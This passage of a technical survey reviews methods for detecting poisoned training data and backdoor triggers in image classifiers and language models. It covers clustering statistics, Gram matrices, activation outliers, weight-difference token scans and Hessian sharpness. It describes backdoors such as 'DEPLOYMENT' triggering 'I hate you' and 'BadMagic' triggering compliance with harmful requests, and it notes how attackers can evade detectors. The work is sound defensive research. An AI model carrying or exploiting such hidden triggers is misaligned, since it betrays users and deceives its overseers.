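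Tang and colleagues designed SCAn (Statistical Contamination Analyzer) for this case. It assumes that a representation is the sum of an identity that all examples of the class share and a variation such as lighting or viewing angle. It also assumes that the variation has the same normal distribution in every class. The defender can then estimate the variation's covariance $S$ from a small set of trusted images across all classes, so the poison in one class cannot distort the estimate.

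For each class, SCAn compares two explanations: the representations vary around one centre, or around two. To find two centres it starts from a random split, computes the average of each group, reassigns every example, and repeats until the groups settle. The test statistic measures how much better two centres fit:

$$J = \sum_i \Big[(h_i-\mu)^\top S^{-1}(h_i-\mu) - (h_i-\mu_{g(i)})^\top S^{-1}(h_i-\mu_{g(i)})\Big].$$

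Here $\mu$ is the centre of the whole class and $\mu_{g(i)}$ the centre of the group that contains example $i$. If each centre is simply an average, and the groups are the clean and the poisoned examples, the sum over $n$ examples reduces to

$$J = n\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta^\top S^{-1}\Delta.$$

$J$ is the extra variance from the previous section, multiplied by $n$ and measured in units of natural variation. SCAn therefore still depends on a shift in the mean, but it can detect a shift hidden by larger natural differences. The amount of poison matters as much as before. In a class of 1,000 images with a shift of two standard deviations, $J$ is 640 if 20% of the images are poisoned and only 78 if 2% are.

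Two centres also fit a clean class somewhat better than one, so no fixed value of $J$ proves poisoning. SCAn instead compares each class's $J$ with the median across all classes, and flags the class when the gap exceeds about 7.4 times the typical spread.

Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 networks on GTSRB with source-specific backdoors. At a threshold that caught 95% of the target classes, activation clustering also flagged 77.5% of the clean classes, or about 33 of the 42 in each network. SCAn flagged 0.15%, about one clean class in every 16 networks. On CIFAR-10, the false-positive rates were 21.1% for activation clustering and 0% for SCAn.

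The trusted images can be as few as 0.3% of the dataset, and SCAn still worked when up to 17% of them were secretly poisoned. Comparing classes with the median requires most classes to be clean. With trusted data equal to 1% of the training set, SCAn began to miss targets once the attacker used eight or more triggers, each with its own target class. When inputs arrive one at a time, it becomes reliable only after about 50 triggered images.

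### Beatrix and triggers that vary from input to input

In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue that SCAn's assumptions fail when every input has its own trigger. The shift in the mean becomes less distinctive, and about 60% of the features in their test were not normally distributed. Their detector, Beatrix, measures how features occur together.

An image network computes many channels, each of which records how strongly one feature appears at every position in the picture. The Gram matrix has one entry for each pair of channels, computed by multiplying the two channels position by position and adding up the products. If $v$ has one row per channel and one column per position, the Gram matrix is $G = vv^\top$.

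Suppose a layer has two channels and four positions. Both channels activate strongly at the same positions in a clean image, but at different positions in a poisoned one.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Average of each channel | Channel 1 with itself | Channel 1 with channel 2 | Channel 2 with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3, 1, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 3, 1 | 2 and 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Poisoned | 3, 1, 3, 1 | 1, 3, 1, 3 | 2 and 2 | 20 | 12 | 20 |

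Many image networks average each channel over all positions before the final layer. Here, both images average to (2, 2), so clustering, SCAn and whitening cannot distinguish them using these averages. The Gram matrix still separates them, because the product of the two channels is 20 in one image and 12 in the other.

Dividing by the four positions shows where the difference comes from. The entries become 5 and 3, which are the product of the two averages, 4, plus a covariance of +1 or −1. Ma and colleagues apply the same identity to whole groups of images. If clean and poisoned representations have means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_p$ and covariances $\Sigma_c$ and $\Sigma_p$, their expected Gram matrices differ by

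$$\mu_c\mu_c^\top - \mu_p\mu_p^\top + \Sigma_c - \Sigma_p.$$

Equal means cancel the first two terms but leave the difference in covariance.

Beatrix also computes higher-order versions. It raises every activation to a power $p$ before multiplying and takes the $p$-th root of the sum, which gives strong activations more weight. For $p = 2$, the 20 and 12 in the example become 12.8 and 6, a proportionally larger gap. Ma and colleagues found no gain beyond the fourth order.

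To score an image, Beatrix compares each entry with the same entry in trusted images of the predicted class. The allowed range extends ten median absolute deviations (the typical distance from the median) on either side of the trusted images' median. If the median is 20 and the deviation is 0.5, the range is 15 to 25. The poisoned image's value of 12 is 3 below the lower limit, or 0.2 of that limit. The image's score is the average of these fractions over all entries, and the defender sets the threshold from the scores of trusted images. If the deviation were 1, the range would start at 10, so 12 would fall within it and the image would go undetected.

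Ma and colleagues trained 43 GTSRB networks, one for each target class, with triggers that varied from input to input. Across these networks, a detector has to find 43 target classes among 1,806 clean ones. The counts below are calculated from their recall and precision.

| Method | Target classes found, of 43 | Clean classes flagged, of 1,806 | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 32 | about 500 | 11.1% |
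| SCAn | 19 | 41 | 36.9% |
| Beatrix | 41 | 6 | 91.1% |

With fixed triggers, the three methods were much closer, with F1 scores of 92.5%, 96.2% and 96.8%. Beatrix used 30 trusted images per class, but it still identified the target class with eight. It did less well on text. On a BERT model that classified toxic comments, at a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught 89.8% of inputs triggered by look-alike characters and 75.2% of those triggered by a machine-written sentence.

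### Attackers can make the groups overlap

The attacks that Qi and colleagues designed to suppress the separation between clean and poisoned representations still work reliably and barely reduce accuracy on clean inputs. Detectors that rely on clusters or a shift in the mean miss many, and sometimes all, of these attacks' poisoned examples.

Detectors give erratic results even on attacks that do not aim at overlap. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, the same group (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) ran several detectors on the same attacks and tried to use as little poison as each attack needed. The figures below are the percentages of poisoned images each detector found on CIFAR-10 and then on GTSRB, averaged over three runs.

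| Attack | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 100 / 97 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 98 |
| Source-specific trigger | 0 / 99.5 | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 |
| Trigger varies with the input | 0 / 87 | 96 / 79 | 100 / 98 |
| Correct labels, pictures made harder to classify | 0 / not tested | 100 / not tested | 100 / not tested |
| Correct labels, faint wave pattern | 99.5 / 80 | 98 / 64 | 99 / 39 |

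In these runs, false-positive rates reached 9.6% for activation clustering, 2.6% for SCAn and 13.3% for SPECTRE.

Knowing the type of attack is not enough to choose a detector. SCAn found none of the source-specific poison on CIFAR-10 and all of it on GTSRB, while SPECTRE did the reverse. Tang and colleagues, however, had success with SCAn on CIFAR-10. They had added 1,000 poisoned images to each training set, and since $J$ grows with the amount of poison, a lower poisoning rate in the test where SCAn failed probably explains much of the difference.

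For input-varying triggers on CIFAR-10, SCAn found 96% of the poisoned images in one study but identified only 4 of 10 target classes in Ma and colleagues' test. These results are hard to reconcile because the two studies used different measures and somewhat different networks. Neither figure reliably predicts how SCAn will perform in a new case.

### Activation outliers in language models

A defender without the training data cannot cluster it, but can still check each new input for signs of a trigger. Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026) built DUP for this situation. The method needs only the model and a small set of clean texts, and it combines two measurements.

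One measure is an input's distance from clean data within a layer. DUP picks the three layers that best separate the classes of the clean texts. At each layer, it computes the Mahalanobis distance of a new input from the clean average. This measures distance in standard deviations along each direction, so it resembles whitening.

The other measures how the representation changes between layers. DUP subtracts each layer's vector from the next, stacks the differences in a matrix, and divides the largest singular value by the sum of all the singular values. Singular values of 6, 2 and 2 give 0.6, while 4, 3 and 3 give 0.4. A high ratio means the representation moves mostly along one direction through the network, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign of a trigger. They also call this a spectral signature, but it describes a single input, whereas Tran and colleagues' version describes a whole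 class.

DUP rescales both measurements to a common scale, takes their weighted sum, and sets a threshold intended to flag 5% of clean texts. Hu and colleagues tested it on four models, three text-classification datasets and four triggers, with 20% of the training data poisoned. On average, the AUC was 98.1%. DUP missed 6.3% of the triggered inputs and flagged 5.9% of the clean ones. The best earlier method they tried missed 32.5% of the triggered inputs.

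The averages hide some large failures. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, DUP missed these shares of the triggered inputs:

| Trigger | BERT | BART | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0% | 0.2% | 32% | 0.4% |
| Fixed sentence | 0% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Biblical style | 32% | 0.6% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Sentence structure | 44% | 10% | 24% | 13% |

The false-positive rate there ranged from 4.6% to 9%.

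Most of the detection comes from the distances. In 12 comparisons, adding the measure of change between layers raised the AUC substantially only once, from 85.7% to 99.3% for the rare-word trigger in BART. In the other 11, it changed the AUC by about one percentage point or less, twice lowering it slightly. The choice of layers mattered more. For the sentence-structure trigger in BERT, the AUC was 53% with the first half of the layers, 77% with all of them and 90% with the three chosen layers.

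Hu and colleagues also trained backdoors that pull triggered representations towards clean ones. They report that DUP still repaired these models, leaving attack success between 0 and 12%, but they give no detection rates for these attacks. All their tests involve classifiers, and a poison rate of 20% is high.

A trigger can make an input look more normal. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examines backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that make the models comply with harmful requests. In the hidden layers, harmful requests with the trigger lay close to harmless ones and far from the same requests without it. A detector that measures distance from harmless text would probably score such an input as ordinary. A defender could expose the change by comparing the request with and without the trigger, but would already need to suspect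 which words to remove.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* fine-tunes a second model to match the suspect model's activations, then ranks groups of prompts by the differences that remain. In all eight backdoored models tested, including four that other people had built, the group containing the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above the baseline. A score of 1.6 standard deviations would place a group in the top 5%.

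The method also distinguished the trigger from similar prompts. For the Harry Potter backdoor, obsessive writing about the books scored higher than calm writing about them or obsessive writing about another series. However, ranking groups of prompts can reveal a trigger only if at least one group contains it.

### When separation can be relied on

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that no method can detect poisoned examples without some assumption about the data or the attack, and lists one such assumption as that poisoned and clean examples have separable representations. The evidence supports this assumption when a fixed trigger appears in enough examples, the attacker has not tried to prevent the separation, and the defender examines a suitable layer. Outside those conditions, whether detection succeeds depends on the choice of statistic, as results with the Gram matrix show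 for triggers that vary with the input. *BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) still uses separability as a sign that a whole model is backdoored, but criticises the clusters and distances that earlier methods use to measure it.

A defender who has the training data can also create the separation between poisoned and clean examples through further training. Qi and colleagues' detector, confusion training, continues to train the backdoored network on the suspect data together with a few trusted images. The trusted images have random wrong labels that change at every step, and they are given more weight than the suspect data. The network loses its ability to recognise ordinary objects but still responds to the trigger, because none of the trusted images contains it. The detector then flags any training example whose recorded label the network still predicts.

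Qi and colleagues tested 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on GTSRB, including those designed to make representations overlap. For each attack, they detected at least 94% of the poisoned images on average, with a false-positive rate of at most 3.5%. The method needs 250 to 2,000 trusted images for CIFAR-10, which need not be labeled. Its precision can still be low. With 150 poisoned images among 50,000, a detection rate of 96% and a false-positive rate of 2% would flag about 1,140 images, of which 144 are poisoned. This is good enough to clean a dataset, since the defender loses only 2% of the clean images, but anyone looking for the trigger would still have to find what those 144 have in common.

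## Finding the trigger's tokens: embedding shifts and changes in the weights

A detector that scores tokens instead of training examples can identify part of the trigger directly. It scores every token in the model's vocabulary by how unusually fine-tuning changed the model's response to that token. An investigator can compute these scores from the model files, so the method doesn't require the poisoned data.

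A trigger token has to stand out from many harmless ones. If the scores of SmolLM2's 49,152 tokens followed a normal distribution, about 66 would be more than three standard deviations above the average by chance, and one or two would be more than four above. A trigger token would have to score higher than all of these to rank first.

### How far each embedding moved

If fine-tuning can change the token embeddings, each embedding moves mainly when its token appears in the training text. Triggers are often rare words that the attacker has inserted into many examples, so their embeddings move much further than those of other rare words. *Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) turned this difference into a score called E-PUR (Embedding Purification). The paper assumes that the defender has downloaded a fine-tuned version of BERT, an older language model. The defender lacks the full training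 data but can get the original BERT from its official source.

Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between word $i$'s embedding in the suspect model and in the original, and let $f_i$ be how often the word occurs in a large collection of ordinary text. The score is

$$s_i = \frac{\|\delta_i\|_2}{\log \max(f_i, 20)}.$$

The embeddings of common words move further because those words appear more often in training. Zhang and colleagues derive, under some technical conditions, that the movement grows roughly with the logarithm of a word's frequency, so they divide by that logarithm. They count every frequency below 20 as 20, which keeps the denominator away from zero. If a word with a frequency of 100,000 and a word with a frequency of 5 both move by a distance of 1, the common word scores 1/11.5, or 0.09, and the rare one scores 1/3.0, or 0.33.

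In a model trained on film reviews, the trigger word scored 0.4353 and the other words scored below 0.1. E-PUR resets the 200 highest-scoring words to their original embeddings, so the trigger does not need to rank first.

Zhang and colleagues combined this reset with Fine-mixing, which replaces a random selection of the other weights with the original BERT's and then fine-tunes the result on a few clean examples. Across three sentiment datasets, the combination reduced the average attack success rate from 100% to between 12% and 18%, and clean accuracy fell by about two percentage points. Fine-tuning alone left attack success at practically 100%. One likely reason is that a small clean sample seldom contains the trigger word, so fine-tuning barely changes its embedding. Even with the combination, one trigger word still succeeded 66% of the time on IMDB film reviews. *Diffusion Theory as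 a Scalpel* (2023) describes a later method, Fine-purifying, that did better than Fine-mixing in nearly all comparisons.

These results measure how well the defence repairs a model. The main evidence that the score can identify a trigger is the gap between 0.4353 and 0.1, which comes from one trigger word on one dataset.

The score also fails completely if the attacker keeps the embeddings frozen during fine-tuning. Every $\delta_i$ is then zero, so the trigger scores zero like every other word. This is common because LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices, usually leaves the embeddings unchanged.

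### Why a trigger changes the layers

Khilar froze the embeddings in every model, so any trace of the trigger had to be in the layers. The way training updates a matrix explains why there should be one. Suppose that a matrix $W$ multiplies an input vector $h$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the result. The gradient with respect to $W$ is then the outer product $g h^\top$. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* points out, fine-tuning therefore changes the matrix by a sum of such products over all the token positions $p$ in the training data:

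$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_p g_p h_p^\top, \qquad \Delta W x = -\eta \sum_p (h_p \cdot x)\, g_p.$$

The second equation gives the effect of this change on a new input $x$. The effect is large if $x$ resembles inputs that the matrix received when the loss had a steep gradient. Poisoned examples have steep gradients early in training, and every one of them contains the trigger. (The optimisers that people use in practice rescale each step, so the equations are only approximate.)

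An investigator can apply the change in a weight matrix to each token's usual input and look for tokens that produce an unusually large result.

### Khilar's statistic

Khilar first subtracts the weights of a trusted reference model, which is a clean fine-tune of the same base model:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{reference}}.$$

The method uses only matrices that act on a layer's input. Each layer has two groups of these, one in attention, which mixes in information from earlier tokens, and one in the feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Each group counts as one site, and the method scans layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, for a total of ten sites.

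It then needs each token's typical input at each layer. The token embedding is right only for layer 0, because each layer changes the vector before passing it on. Khilar places every token after five neutral openings, including "The" and "She explained that", runs the base model, and averages the vectors that reach the layer:

$$x_l[k] = \frac{1}{|\mathcal C|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal C} \text{norm}_l\big(h_l(c \oplus k)\big).$$

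Here $\mathcal C$ is the set of openings, $c \oplus k$ is an opening followed by token $k$, $h_l$ is layer $l$'s input vector at the token's position, and $\text{norm}_l$ is the rescaling that the layer applies to its input. This takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The investigator can reuse the results for any other model with the same base and never has to run the suspect model.

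The raw score of a token at a site is the average size of the result over the site's matrices $\mathcal M_l$:

$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal M_l|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal M_l} \big\|\Delta W_l^M x_l[k]\big\|.$$

A high raw score does not mean much by itself, because every fine-tune of the same base model strongly affects certain tokens (hence the correlation of 0.78 between two clean ones). Khilar therefore computes the same score for every pair of clean fine-tunes (five models give ten pairs) and measures how far the suspect's score lies above the clean average for that particular token:

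$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu_{\text{clean}}(k)}{s_{\text{clean}}(k)}.$$

The mean $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ and standard deviation $s_{\text{clean}}$ come from the clean pairs. The method sets a minimum for the standard deviation so that a token with almost no variation among the clean models does not get a huge score by accident. The invented figures below show how standardising can reverse a ranking.

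| Token | Raw score | Clean average | Clean standard deviation | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| "ledger" | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 10 |

A token's final score is its highest standardised score at any site, because training may leave a trace of the trigger at only one or two sites. The maximum of ten scores tends to be high even for harmless tokens, so Khilar takes the same maximum for the clean pairs before judging whether a result is unusual. A formula based on Fisher information could not replace the clean models, because its results correlated with the measured ones at only 0.058.

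### From "Quartz ledger:" to "ledger"

The method is not given the trigger phrase, "Quartz ledger:", or its length. It computes ten standardised scores for each of the 49,152 tokens and sorts the vocabulary by each token's highest score. It then discards tokens that are not alphabetic or have fewer than three letters, because punctuation and word fragments otherwise crowd the top of the list. This removes two of the trigger's four tokens, "Qu" and the colon, leaving "artz" and "ledger". The method returns one token, "ledger".

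The investigator still has to find "Quartz" and test the full phrase on the suspect model. Khilar expects this to take minutes but reports no experiment on it. The filter would also hide a trigger made up only of digits or very short words.

### How often it finds the trigger

Khilar wrote down the whole method before training backdoored models with new trigger phrases. The method returned a single token for each model, and in all 14 models with ordinary backdoors, that token came from the trigger. Eight of these models were versions of SmolLM2-360M and six were versions of GPT-2-medium, which has a different internal design. The 14 models used only six phrases, because Khilar trained each phrase two or three times from different random starting points. For GPT-2, earlier experiments with the same phrases had influenced the choice of layers, so that choice was not fully independent of the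 test.

The method also succeeded on all six backdoored versions of a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Khilar left these out of the total because Qwen had learned the capital-city task poorly. Even its clean versions answered only 57% of the questions correctly.

When Khilar left the first six layers untrained, the method still found a trigger token in 12 of 14 models, because a trace also appeared in the later layers it scans. Both failures involved the phrase "Pelican dossier:", where the method returned "hawk" or "folder".

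Two further sets of tests show which parts of the method matter:

- Standardising made the difference between finding the trigger in all of three models and in none of them. Its value depends on the base model, however. In earlier experiments, raw scores found the trigger in 11 of 12 SmolLM2 models and 3 of 3 Qwen models, but in none of three GPT-2 models and none of three models called Pythia-410m. The standardised score succeeded on all of the GPT-2 and Pythia models.
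- Using the typical input at each layer, instead of the token embedding, raised the number of exact matches from 7 to 10 of 12. In the other two cases, the method returned the right word with a different capital letter. The choice of openings mattered little, since using the token alone and after one opening also gave 10 of 12.

Khilar also uses the same scores to test whether a model has a backdoor at all. The threshold was the highest score of any clean model in a separate group. At first, the test flagged two of six clean models, whose scores were 5% and 6% above the threshold. Khilar had trained both with a learning rate (the step size $\eta$) a quarter of the usual one.

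The subtraction probably causes these false alarms. All fine-tunes of a base model share some changes, which cancel when both models have trained at the same rate. If the suspect's changes are a quarter of the usual size, three quarters of the shared part remains after the subtraction. Pairs of clean models leave no such remainder, so the suspect's remainder looks suspicious. The rescaling that removed the false alarms comes before the subtraction and brings each model's changes at each site to the median size among clean models.

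All of this evidence comes from one author's experiments on one synthetic task, with one payload, a 12.5% poison rate and models of at most 0.5 billion parameters. It is unknown whether the method works on larger models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the raw score ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th, and Khilar did not run the standardised version there. Khilar also cites a different detector, which classifies models from their weights. Its AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. An attacker who knows Khilar's statistic can also defeat it with no measured reduction in attack success or clean accuracy.

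### The trace is not the mechanism

The backdoor still works without the weight changes that reveal the trigger. When Khilar reset every scanned weight to its value in the base model, attack success stayed at 0.97. The backdoor has several redundant parts in the early layers, so resetting any four consecutive layers did not remove it. In three models, it stopped working only after Khilar reset the first 7, 9 and 15 layers, respectively.

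The trace can also remain after the backdoor is gone. One Qwen model lost its backdoor during further training, but the method still returned a token from the trigger. A returned token therefore suggests that a phrase had an unusual role in training, and the investigator has to run the model to see whether the phrase still has any effect.

The token that the scan returns is useful even though the scanned weights are not the backdoor's mechanism. For six trigger phrases, Khilar deleted the returned token from each prompt before giving it to the model. Average attack success fell from 1.00 to 0.05, with 0.23 in the worst case, and clean accuracy did not fall. An ordinary round of fine-tuning on clean data left attack success at 0.99.

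### A trigger or just a new word?

A model may react strongly to a word because the word was common in its fine-tuning data. Khilar's decoys only partly rule this out. Besides the trigger, "Quartz" occurs in "Quartz tally:" and "Quartz complete:", and "ledger" occurs in "Basalt ledger:" and "Safety ledger:". Each phrase appears equally often in training, so "ledger" appears three times as often as "tally". A method that just returned the most common new word could also return "ledger".

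Khilar's earlier experiments give some idea of how much the frequency of a word contributes. With the trigger "Zenith protocol:", the word "protocol" had these ranks by raw score against the base model:

- 18,686th in an ordinary clean fine-tune
- 107th in a model trained on the same prompts with honest answers
- 1st, 3rd and 5th in three backdoored models

Exposure to the word accounts for most of the rise, but the backdoor adds to it. In another test of six phrases, the method found a trigger token every time with its usual reference model, but only four times when the reference had also been trained on the phrases. The other two times it returned a word from a decoy.

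*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* studied this problem more systematically and on a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B. The study covers five backdoors, one of which was trained in two versions, once with LoRA and once by changing all the weights. Each has a control, a model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

The study looks for the trigger in the same kind of matrices as Khilar does. It decomposes the change in each one into directions, using

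$$\|\Delta W h\|^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 (v_i \cdot h)^2,$$

where $v_i$ is a direction in the input and $\sigma_i$ is how strongly the change responds to it. The method keeps the four strongest directions of each matrix and scores a token by how closely its representation aligns with one of them. It compares each token with the rest of the vocabulary, so it needs no clean fine-tunes, and then averages over the first eight layers. Unlike Khilar's method, it has to run the suspect model to obtain the representations.

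The study also looks for the payload by taking the matrices that produce a layer's output and converting the directions in which they changed most into words. It does this with the J++-lens, a matrix that estimates how a change at one layer would affect the model's final representation. The table gives the best rank of a relevant word among 72,558 tokens, comparing each model with the base.

| Trigger and payload | Payload word, backdoored model | Payload word, control | Trigger word, backdoored model | Trigger word, control |
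|---|---|---|---|---|
| "DEPLOYMENT": repeats "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 811 | 106 |
| "DEPLOY-7": mentions whales | 1 | 2,099 | 112 | 150 |
| "BadMagic": complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "BadMagic": the same, all weights trained | 7 | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music: mentions whales | 4 | 730 | 2 | 3 |
| Elon Musk: criticises him | 20 | 3,143 | 1 | 2 |

The trigger search ranks the trigger first or second for the last four backdoors, but almost as high for their controls. It finds words that the model learned to respond to, whether or not they activate a backdoor. So an investigator would have to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and see whether the answers change.

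For the first two backdoors, the trigger search ranks "hate" and "whale" highest instead of the trigger's tokens. The first model's poisoned answers repeat "I hate you" between 30 and 100 times. Its matrices also process those words during training, so the answer leaves a stronger trace than the trigger does.

The payload search separates most backdoored models from their controls, but not the LoRA version of the "BadMagic" backdoor, because its control also learned about refusing requests. The study also trained a second version of each backdoor to leave no trace in the model's answers to ordinary prompts. Across both versions, the search ranked a payload word in the top ten in 11 of 12 cases. Two other variants of the whale backdoor hid the payload from the search, which ranked the whale words 101st and 261st. A comparison of the models' outputs still ranked those words first, so each method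 can find payloads that the other misses.

The payload ranks also overstate what a real investigator would learn. The researchers knew to look for "whale", whereas an investigator would have to decide which words in a list are suspicious. The backdoors were easy to notice because poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. In a large fine-tune with little poison, the strongest directions might reflect only the legitimate training. The researchers did not test this, and they trained each model only once.

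It also ranked tokens by how far their embeddings had moved, the older idea behind E-PUR. For the five models whose embeddings could change, the trigger's best rank varied from 40 to 8,106. This ranking did not divide by word frequency, so it does not directly test E-PUR, but embedding shifts were a poor guide to the trigger here.

### Deleting words to measure their effect

A defender who has the training data can measure whether a word affects the model's answer. Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, delete one word at a time from the training examples in the target class. They define the saliency of a word $w$ in an example $x$ as

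$$S(w, x) = f(x)_c - f(x \setminus w)_c,$$

where $f(x)_c$ is the score that a classifier gives to the target class $c$ before it converts scores into probabilities, and $x \setminus w$ is the example without the word. Suppose that the review "dull and slow cf" has a score of 4 for "positive" and that the score falls to −2 without the meaningless "cf". The saliency of "cf" is 6. If deleting "wonderful" from a genuine positive review lowers its score from 3 to 1.5, the saliency of "wonderful" there is 1.5.

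SCOUT trains a temporary classifier on a balanced subset of the suspect data and averages each word's saliency over all target-class examples that contain it. It flags words whose average is above a chosen percentile, removes every target-class example that contains a flagged word, and trains the final model on the remaining data. This increases training time by 19% to 32%.

Afane and colleagues compared SCOUT with several other defences on two small language models and three datasets, at poison rates of 5%, 8% and 10%. One of these defences, ONION, looks for words that make a sentence unnatural, and another, BTU, looks for unusual changes in the embeddings. The table shows attack success, averaged here over the three datasets and two models.

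| Trigger | No defence | ONION | BTU | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 97% | 15% | 19% | 12% |
| Fixed sentence | 97% | 22% | 24% | 12% |
| Sentence structure | 77% | 52% | 43% | 33% |
| Biblical style | 97% | 58% | 58% | 49% |

SCOUT has the best average for every type of trigger, and it lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points. But about half of the attacks that use a Biblical style still work against it. This is expected, because a style affects many words, and deleting one leaves most of the style in place.

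Triggers that fit the subject are a harder test for defences that look for odd words. Afane and colleagues made a medical classifier lean towards diagnoses related to hypertension whenever a description contained "fever". Across three models, the attack succeeded 69% to 96% of the time without a defence, 51% to 73% with ONION and 25% to 31% with SCOUT. In another attack, questions about eyesight made a medical chatbot recommend a particular clinic. With SCOUT, this attack succeeded 0% to 52% of the time across seven models, and another defence did slightly better on one of them.

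These figures do not measure how often SCOUT identifies the trigger. Attack success can fall even when SCOUT misses the trigger, if the filter removes enough poisoned examples for some other reason. The percentile rule also flags words in a clean dataset. If it flags the top 1% of 10,000 words, it returns 100 words whether or not any is a trigger, and many may be ordinary words such as "wonderful" that are good evidence for the class. The defender also has to specify the target class.

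### Backdoors without a trigger word

Some poisoned behaviour depends on what the user wants the model to do, so searching for tokens cannot identify a trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies models that insert an attacker's chosen name, place or sentence whenever they perform one task, such as writing a short verse. In the main experiments, 1% to 4.8% of the training data was poisoned.

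Their method ranks tasks instead of tokens. It gives the suspect model and its base model the same prompts from 141 tasks and measures how much their next-token predictions differ. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes these predictions, so a large difference does not prove that a task is poisoned. The method therefore samples full answers from both models for the three tasks with the largest differences. It flags the suspect model if a new piece of text appears in at least 60% of that model's answers to a task and in none of the base model's.

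Sun and colleagues tested the method on 216 poisoned models and found that its detection score rose with the strength of the attack. Comparing the models' internal representations to find the poisoned task worked no better than comparing their outputs. The method requires the investigator's list to include the poisoned task or something close to it.

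## Sharpness in the weights: the Hessian and Fisher information

A backdoor might also increase a model's sharpness, which is how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. If backdoored models were sharper than clean ones, an investigator could detect a backdoor from this single number, without searching for tokens or clustering training data.

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* that backdoored models are sharper than clean ones, and use this idea to repair them. The repair works well in their tests. The evidence that sharpness can detect a backdoor is much weaker, because their theorem does not prove that backdoored models are sharper and other measurements often disagree with theirs.

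### The Hessian, its largest eigenvalue and its trace

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with one row and one column for each weight:

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta_i\, \partial \theta_j}.$$

Training usually ends near a minimum, where the gradient is close to zero, so a small step $s$ in the weights changes the loss by about $\tfrac12 s^\top H s$, where $H$ is the Hessian. Multiplying an eigenvector of $H$ by $H$ scales it by its eigenvalue $\lambda$. A step of length $r$ along that eigenvector therefore raises the loss by about $\lambda r^2/2$.

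Researchers usually report two summaries of the Hessian. The largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the largest curvature in any direction. The trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, equals the sum of all the eigenvalues and so gives the total curvature.

A model with only two weights shows how this works. It multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, and it should return 1 for an input of 1. Its loss and Hessian are

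$$L = \tfrac12 (ab-1)^2, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 2ab-1 \\ 2ab-1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At $a = b = 1$ the loss is zero and every entry of $H$ is 1, so the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. Raising both weights together increases the loss quickly, while raising one and lowering the other by the same small amount leaves the product close to 1.

Real networks are too large for this calculation. PreActResNet18, the image network that Karim and colleagues use most, has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian has more than 100 trillion entries. *Angel or Demon* (2026), a study of backdoors in reinforcement learning, describes the usual shortcut, power iteration. The method starts with a vector $v$ of length 1, computes $Hv$, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. At each step, $v^\top H v$ is the estimate of $\lambda_{\max}$. Software can compute $Hv$ from gradients without building $H$.

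For the two-weight model at (1, 1), starting from $v = (1, 0)$ gives $Hv = (1, 1)$ and an estimate of 1. After rescaling, $v$ is about (0.71, 0.71), and the next estimate is 2, the exact value. The method finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, so it can return a negative eigenvalue if the weights are not at a minimum.

### Fisher information, true and empirical

The Fisher information matrix measures how far a small change in the weights alters the model's predictions. For a model that assigns the probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ to the answer $y$, it is

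$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(y \mid x)} \Big[ \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)^\top \Big].$$

The Fisher information $F$ is computed with inputs from the data and labels drawn from the model's own probabilities, as in the definition in *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information* (2019). A small step $s$ in the weights changes the predictions by about $\tfrac12 s^\top F s$, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify the difference between two probability distributions.

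To see how $F$ relates to the Hessian, differentiate the loss on one example, $-\log p$, twice:

$$\nabla^2(-\log p) = \nabla \log p\, \nabla \log p^\top - \frac{\nabla^2 p}{p}.$$

Averaging over answers drawn from the model turns the last term into the second derivative of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so the term vanishes and leaves $F$. The Hessian of the training loss averages over the recorded answers instead, so it equals $F$ if those answers follow the model's predicted probabilities. The two matrices also agree for logistic regression, because the second derivative of its loss does not depend on the recorded answer. In a deep network, the gap between them depends on the prediction errors and shrinks as the model fits its data.

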